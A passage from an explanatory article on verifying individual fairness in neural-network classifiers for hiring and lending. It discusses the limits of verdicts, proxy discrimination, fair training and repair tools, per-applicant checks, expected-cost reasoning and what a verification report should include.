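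Such a pair still proves that the protected attribute can change the network's decision, so it may be worth looking for realistic pairs nearby. But it doesn't show that the network would treat any real applicant unfairly.

A "verified" result doesn't have this weakness. A proof that covers every combination of values also covers every real person, so including impossible people makes a "verified" result stronger, even though it makes a "falsified" one weaker.

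Narrowing the domain partly answers the objection. Biswas and Rajan's targeted queries, for example, let a user exclude everyone over 70. But separate ranges for each attribute can't exclude a mismatch between two attributes. The user would have to add a condition linking them, such as "number 14 only with a master's degree". Constraint solvers handle such conditions easily. FairQuant is less suited to them because its regions are simple sets of ranges.

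### Pairs close to the threshold

In some counterexamples, the network has low confidence in its decisions about both people. Confidence-based fairness excludes these by counting a pair only if the network's confidence in at least one of the two decisions is high enough. Confidence is the probability that the network assigns to its own decision, computed with the sigmoid function.

The hiring network outputs −0.48 for the man with an interview score of 1 and three years of experience. The sigmoid turns this into a 38 per cent probability of a positive decision, so the network rejects him with 62 per cent confidence. The table shows how many of the six counterexample pairs remain as the required confidence rises.

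| Required confidence | Score must be at least this far from 0 | Counterexample pairs left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 3 |
| 65% | 0.62 | 0 |

If the required confidence were 65 per cent, the network would count as fair, although its decisions would be the same. Sex shifts a score by at most 0.6, too little to overturn a decision made with that much confidence.

The looser definition is useful for setting aside pairs that depend on rounding or noise. But it also misses any bias too small to overturn a confident decision, even when that bias makes the network narrowly reject a man for a job because of his sex.

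### Discrimination through other attributes

A postcode can stand in for the protected attribute, as college rank does in FairSquare's hiring example. Suppose a lender's network looks only at an applicant's postcode, approving everyone from the north of a city and rejecting everyone from the south. The two groups below live mostly in different parts of the city.

| | From the north (approved) | From the south (rejected) | Approval rate |
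|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Group B | 200 | 800 | 20% |

The network doesn't use group membership, so no counterexample pair exists and "verified" is correct. But the ratio of the approval rates is 0.25, far below the 0.80 that the 80 per cent rule requires. The check doesn't detect this disparity because it changes a person's group but keeps the postcode fixed, although group and postcode usually go together in this city.

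The relaxed definition of similarity, which also allows differences in unprotected attributes, can detect this case. If the two people may also differ in postcode, a member of group A from the north and a member of group B from the south form a counterexample pair.

The relaxed definition is much stricter than it looks, though. Suppose a hiring network ignores sex and accepts everyone with at least three years of experience. If experience may differ by one year, a woman with three years and a man with two form a counterexample pair, although sex played no part in either decision. To pass, the network would have to treat a woman with two years like a man with three, a man with three like a woman with four, and so on up the range, which means experience could never affect its decisions.

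Allowing even a small difference in an attribute therefore amounts to protecting that attribute too. This may be what a lender wants for postcodes, but it rarely makes sense for experience or income. So a counterexample from one of Fairify's relaxed queries isn't necessarily evidence about sex or race. The method also works only for attributes that the user names, but a network can infer a person's group from a combination of others.

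### A network that rejects everyone

Two negative decisions count as a fair pair, so a network that rejects everyone is verified.

Subtracting 3 from every score in the hiring network would make it useless, because every applicant would get the same decision. FairQuant's upper limits for the whole domain would fall from 2.64 to −0.36 for women and from 2.37 to −0.63 for men. Both are below 0, so FairQuant would still certify the entire domain as fair, at the first step and without splitting it.

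Accuracy doesn't always reveal the problem. About 88 per cent of the clients in the bank data declined the deposit, so a network that predicted "no" for everyone would be about 88 per cent accurate. The eight bank networks that Biswas and Rajan tested have accuracies between 88.22 and 89.55 per cent.

The German credit data have a similar imbalance, with 700 good risks among 1,000 borrowers. GC4, the network that came closest to verification, is right in 70.67 per cent of cases, hardly more than if it classified every borrower as a good risk. It may have come so close partly because its decision rarely changes, whatever the input.

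Narrowing the domain can have the same effect. The hiring network is individually fair for interview scores from 3 to 5 because it accepts all 36 applicants in that range. The narrower domain leaves out everyone the network rejects, including the men it rejects because of their sex.

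## What should follow from each verdict before deployment?

Kim and colleagues propose that a developer may use a provably fair network as it is but should not use a provably unfair one for anyone in the domain. If the result is undecided, they propose that the developer measure how fair the network is, for example by calculating the share of the domain that a verifier can certify.

In practice, this rule gives little guidance. By their definitions, all 32 networks in their study are undecided, so the rule treats a network with known counterexamples like one whose fairness is still open. A more useful rule separates the two:

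| Result | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Verified | Check that the network makes useful decisions, compare acceptance rates between groups, then deploy it |
| Falsified (at least one counterexample pair) | Confirm the pair on the deployed software, then change the network or add a safeguard before using it |
| Undecided | Keep looking for a definite answer, and treat the network as possibly unfair until there is one |

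Even a verified network needs the extra checks, because a network that rejects everyone also passes, and so does one that discriminates by postcode.

### Full verification or a tolerated share?

A developer who accepts only verified networks would have to reject all 32. The alternative is to require that a minimum share of the input domain be fair. Kim and colleagues give "at least 80%" as an example. The table shows FairQuant's results under several such requirements.

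| Required fair share | Networks shown to meet it | Networks shown to miss it | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| 99% | 2 | 7 | 23 |
| 95% | 12 | 0 | 20 |
| 90% | 17 | 0 | 15 |
| 80% | 20 | 0 | 12 |

A lower requirement lets more networks pass, but it doesn't remove undecided results. FairQuant certified 79.93 per cent of the domain as fair for AC2 and left 20.06 per cent undecided. AC2 meets the 80 per cent requirement if at least 0.07 per cent of the domain is both undecided and fair, but FairQuant didn't prove this.

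The main argument for full verification is that a high percentage of fair predictions doesn't help the people who get the unfair ones. In Zhang and Sun's example from a large health dataset, one training method produced a network whose prediction stayed the same for 99.10 per cent of the test cases when the person's sex was changed, but not for the other 0.90 per cent, who were 393 people.

One argument for a tolerated share is that full verification gives very different networks the same verdict. GC5 and AC5 both fail, although FairQuant certified nearly all of the domain for one and less than a fifth for the other. Another argument, made by Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025) in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, is that a classifier with violations may still be acceptable if the pairs that reveal them never appear in use.

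That argument is weaker for decisions about people than it seems. Suppose a man with an interview score of 1 and three years of experience applies to the hiring network, and no woman with the same record ever does. The pair never appears, but the network has still rejected him because of his sex.

The objection that full verification would reject almost everything is also weaker than the table suggests, because a developer can retrain the network without the protected attribute as an input. This approach, called fairness through unawareness, rules out counterexample pairs without a verifier. Other inputs can still reveal the attribute, so it isn't a complete solution. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives names on a CV and browsing history as examples, and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) adds location.

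Full verification is therefore a reasonable condition for deployment when a developer can do without the protected attribute. A certified share is better for comparing networks or tracking progress than as a pass mark, especially since it can be high even when few real applicants fall in the certified regions.

### Steps after an undecided result

It makes sense to start with the cheapest steps and those most likely to end the matter.

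| Step | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Search for counterexample pairs | That the network is unfair | Whether the network is fair, if the search finds nothing |
| Allow more time or use another tool | Either answer | Any regions that remain unsettled |
| Narrow the question | Fairness for a chosen population | Fairness for everyone else |
| Use the network only in certified regions | Fair automatic decisions in those regions | How to decide all other cases |
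| Retrain or repair the network | Possibly a fairer network | Whether the new network is fair, until it is verified |

The search for counterexamples comes first because a single counterexample pair is enough to falsify the fairness property. HyFair, the tool by Akash and colleagues, alternates between a solver, which finds starting points, and a random search around them. On AC2, which has 90 possible combinations of protected attributes, it found an average of 18.6 counterexamples, compared with 0.6 for Fairify.

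HyFair also ranks violations by severity. It counts how many clearly different scores the network gives one person as the protected attributes change. Only about four of the 2,245 counterexamples on AC2 reached the highest count, 19, and a developer can look at those first. Having many counterexamples also helps. Biswas and Rajan quote a developer who said that a hundred examples of a problem would make it much easier to persuade colleagues to fix it.

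If the search finds nothing, trying a second tool is often a better use of time than running the first one longer. For example, FairQuant quickly found counterexamples in every network where Fairify had found none.

Narrowing the question to a specific population has worked poorly so far. None of Biswas and Rajan's queries of this kind, such as those about people with a bachelor's degree or a doctorate, returned "verified". A narrower proof would also protect applicants only if the deployed system made no decisions about anyone outside the chosen population.

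Restricting the network to certified regions uses proofs the developer already has. After FairQuant's first two splits of the hiring domain, the employer could let the network decide about applicants with an interview score of 3 or more and send everyone else to a human reviewer. The software only has to check whether an applicant's attributes fall within the certified ranges. This works well if most applicants are in those regions. It doesn't guarantee that the reviewer treats the others fairly, and the reviewer will get many applicants whom the network would have treated fairly.

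### Training a network to be fair

Zhang and Sun try to avoid the problem by starting with a fair network and keeping it fair throughout training.

They first give a network random weights close to zero and verify it with Fairify. All six starting networks, one for each dataset, passed in 2.3 to 38.1 minutes. Fairify had verified none of the 25 trained networks, which suggests that networks are much easier to verify before training.

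During training, they randomly replace some people's protected attribute with another value. If the attribute has k possible values, the true one stays with probability

e^γ / (e^γ + k − 1)

where γ is a setting chosen before training. With two values and γ = 0, the true value stays half the time, so the attribute the network sees is pure noise. Zhang and Sun choose γ so that, on average, the attribute has no effect on the updates to the relevant weights.

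In tests on nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute, changing the attribute never changed the trained network's decision for anyone in the test data. Average accuracy was 80.17 per cent, compared with 80.84 per cent after ordinary training. The largest loss was on COMPAS, where accuracy fell from 72.53 to 67.75 per cent. On the census data, training took about 2 per cent longer.

Zhang and Sun's theorem shows only that a network is "expected" to be fair after an update, and its proof relies on averages and on updates being small. An effect that averages zero can still be slightly above or below zero in a particular training run. Zhang and Sun present the trained networks as formally proved fair, but they ran Fairify only on the starting networks. The results for the trained networks are therefore strong test results, and a developer should still run a verifier before calling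 such a network verified.

Their comparison also omits the obvious alternative, a network trained without the protected attribute. The new method needs some advantage over that network, such as better accuracy, to justify its use.

### Repairing an existing network

Retraining may be impossible if the network comes from another company or the training data are private. ProF, the tool by Ma and colleagues, instead adjusts an existing network in two steps:

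1. It takes 100 people from the training data and uses bound propagation to calculate how much the last hidden layer can vary among everyone similar to each of them. It then adjusts the earlier layers to reduce that variation, using a small sample of training data to preserve accuracy.
2. It uses a solver to find the smallest change to the final layer that puts the scores of all similar people on the same side of the threshold.

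A solution to the second step is a proof of fairness, but only for those 100 people and the people similar to them. Ma and colleagues measured the effect elsewhere by testing. These are averages over nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute:

| People checked | Treated unfairly before repair | After repair | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 people used for repair | 9.22% | 0% | Proof |
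| Everyone in the dataset | 10.56% | 0.43% | Test |
| 100,000 random inputs | 4.79% | 0.33% | Test |

The repair took 18 seconds on average and cost 2.27 percentage points of accuracy.

These are large improvements, but most of the repaired networks would still be falsified. With sex as the protected attribute in the census data, the share of people treated unfairly fell from 2.74 to 0.79 per cent, or from about 1,340 people to about 390. Accuracy fell from 85.24 to 82.50 per cent. If accuracy fell by the same amount across the whole dataset, the repair would spare about 950 people unfair treatment but produce about 1,340 more wrong predictions.

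When similar people differ only in sex, the proof adds little, because anyone could check the same 100 people by running the network 200 times. The proof is more useful when they may also differ in another attribute, such as working hours, because there can then be too many similar people to check individually. In six tests of this kind, ProF again removed all unfairness for the 100 people and reduced it from 6.68 to 0.52 per cent across the datasets.

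Akash and colleagues use their counterexamples for a less ambitious repair. They derive rules describing where the network discriminates most, use those rules to constrain its decisions, and retrain it on the counterexamples. On AC2, this cut the number of counterexamples their search found from 2,245 to about 770, but it doesn't prove that the network is fair on the remaining inputs.

### Checking each applicant at decision time

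A developer can find out whether a network treats one applicant fairly without a verdict on the whole domain. The software can run that applicant through the network once for each value of the protected attribute. If all the decisions agree, the network is individually fair to that person, even if a verifier timed out on the domain. Kim and colleagues define individual fairness for a single input this way.

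Three applicants to the hiring network show the possible outcomes:

| Interview score | Years of experience | Score as a woman | Score as a man | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.20 | 1.60 | Accept |
| 1 | 5 | −0.20 | −0.80 | Reject |
| 1 | 3 | 0.12 | −0.48 | Decisions differ |

This takes two runs for sex and 90 for all the combinations in HyFair's test, which is still almost instant for a small network. The check uses the deployed software, so bugs in a verifier and differences in rounding don't affect it.

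The system also needs a rule for applicants whose decision changes with the protected attribute. It could refer them to a human reviewer, or give the favourable decision whenever any value of the attribute leads to it. Under the second rule, the final decision depends only on the unprotected attributes, so the whole system is individually fair even though the network is not. In the hiring example, this rule would accept 28 of the 30 women and 28 of the 30 men, whereas the network alone accepts only 22 of the men. A lender might prefer a stricter rule that requires a favourable decision for every value.

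Testing the system on past applicants' records can show how often it would need this rule. In Zhang and Sun's tests of ordinarily trained networks, changing a person's recorded sex changed the decision for 3.64 per cent of people in the census data, 35.9 per cent in the health data and 74.4 per cent in a law school dataset. A human reviewer could handle the affected cases at 3.64 per cent, but at 74.4 per cent the developer should replace the network.

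#### When similar people may differ in other ways

If similar people may also differ slightly in unprotected attributes, each applicant has many possible counterparts, and a few runs are no longer enough to check them all. A verifier can instead check the neighbourhood of one applicant, which is much easier than checking the whole domain. *NNV3* (2026) reports such checks on two networks trained on census data. When only the protected attribute could change, the tool verified fairness for 87 to 89 per cent of people, in under 0.8 seconds each. The percentage fell as the allowed differences in other attributes grew.

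*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turns this kind of check into a certificate for each applicant. For every value of the protected attribute, its algorithm calculates how far the unprotected attributes could move before reaching the decision boundary, and the certificate gives the smallest of these distances. A cryptographic proof lets the applicant confirm, without seeing the network's weights, that the lender calculated the certificate correctly and uses the same network for everyone. On the German credit data, each certificate took about 1.17 minutes.

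However, the steps in the paper's printed algorithm don't compare the decisions for different values of the protected attribute. If followed literally for the hiring applicant with an interview score of 1 and three years of experience, they would give a positive distance of about 0.19, even though the woman is accepted and the man rejected. A lender should therefore also run the simple check.

Gupta and colleagues describe a monitor that compares each new applicant with all previous ones. It raises an alarm if two similar people got different decisions and lists the earlier cases for an expert to examine. The monitor doesn't need access to the network's weights, and it worked on models with more than 350 million parameters, far more than current verifiers can handle. But a run without alarms doesn't prove that the model is fair, because the monitor can only compare people who have applied.

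#### What the check misses

Changing only one input can produce an unrealistic comparison. *FairLay-ML* (2024) gives an example from the census data, a man recorded as a husband who works 80 hours a week as a cleaner. The model predicts a high income for him. If only his sex changes, the model predicts a low income, but the record now describes a female husband. If "husband" also changes to "wife", the model predicts a high income again.

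*Fairness Invariants* (2026) describes a test that changes the protected attribute and updates the attributes that depend on it. For credit decisions, *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) proposes comparing an applicant with a real person from the other group who has similar finances, because changing race but not postcode can create a profile that rarely or never occurs in real life.

Counterfactual fairness is a more demanding test. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a person getting the same decision in a world where they had belonged to a different group. Their postcode, school or job might also have been different in that world, so the test can detect discrimination through such attributes, but it requires assumptions about what causes what.

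A lender may not be allowed to collect the protected attribute or use it in a decision. Because the check tries every value of the attribute, it doesn't need the applicant's true one. But the network still uses the attribute as an input, so the lender would need legal advice. The check also comes too late to support a decision about deployment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) makes this criticism of FairProof, whose certificates offer no guarantee before the system is in use.

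### Weighing the costs of a wrong decision

Suppose a verifier has timed out on a lender's network, and the lender estimates a 10 per cent chance that the network is unfair. Deploying an unfair network would cost €2 million in compensation and repeated assessments, and withholding a fair one €100,000 in extra manual work. These figures are invented.

If p is the chance that the network is unfair, deploying it has the lower expected cost when

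p × 2,000,000 < (1 − p) × 100,000

which means that p must be below 4.8 per cent. At 10 per cent, the lender should not deploy the network yet. But it has other options:

| Option | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 10% × €2,000,000 | €200,000 |
| Withhold | 90% × €100,000 | €90,000 |
| Search first, then decide | €5,000 + 1% × €2,000,000 | €25,000 |
| Deploy with a check for each applicant | €10,000 + 10% × €5,000 | €10,500 |

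The third option is a €5,000 search, assumed to find a counterexample in 90 per cent of unfair networks. If it finds nothing, the chance that the network is unfair falls to 1.1 per cent, which is low enough to deploy it. With this option, an unfair network is deployed in only 1 per cent of all cases.

The last option includes an assumed €10,000 to set up the check. If the network is unfair, the lender also pays €50 each to review 100 applicants whose decisions differ. This is the cheapest option if the reviewers are fair and the lender is allowed to use the protected attribute in this way. None of these figures includes the cost of discrimination through postcodes or similar attributes.

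The result depends heavily on the costs. If deploying an unfair network cost only €500,000, deploying at once would be cheaper than withholding it. The 10 per cent estimate may also be far too low for an ordinary network that uses the protected attribute, since all 32 networks in Kim and colleagues' study were unfair. In that case, the lender should put less effort into finding out whether the network is unfair and more into finding out how many applicants the unfairness affects.

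### What a report should include

A verdict is useful to others only if they know exactly what the tool checked and why it stopped. The table shows what to report, using FairQuant's run on GC5 as an example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Network | GC5, with five hidden layers and 124 hidden neurons, not pruned |
| Property | Same decision for both age groups when all other attributes are equal; a score above 0 is positive |
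| Input domain | All combinations of the German credit attributes, with the range of each |
| Tool | FairQuant, with its version and its depth settings of 15 and 20 |
| Limits | 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory |
| Shares | 99.80% certified, 0% falsified for every pair, 0.19% undecided, with the method of measuring them |
| Counterexamples | One in each of nine regions, with the full pairs |
| Cause of stopping | Reached its own stopping rules after 1.24 seconds |

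The counterexamples already prove GC5 unfair, and the time limit did not affect the undecided share. Without the last two rows, a reader might think GC5 nearly passed and would pass with more time.

Why a verifier stopped matters in other areas of verification too. In Manino and colleagues' test of software verifiers, more than half of the inconclusive results came near the 15-minute limit, but almost a third came within the first few seconds, often because a tool couldn't handle the task. *NNV3* is a good model for reporting this because it gives separate counts for verified, violated, unknown and timed-out cases, along with the average time and the 900-second limit.

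Official rules leave most of these choices to developers. Under the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, systems that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants are classed as high-risk. Their developers must examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, take steps to reduce them, and test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance. The Act doesn't require a formal proof of fairness, so it has no rule for a proof attempt that ends without an answer. ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, covers the use of formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, but not their fairness.
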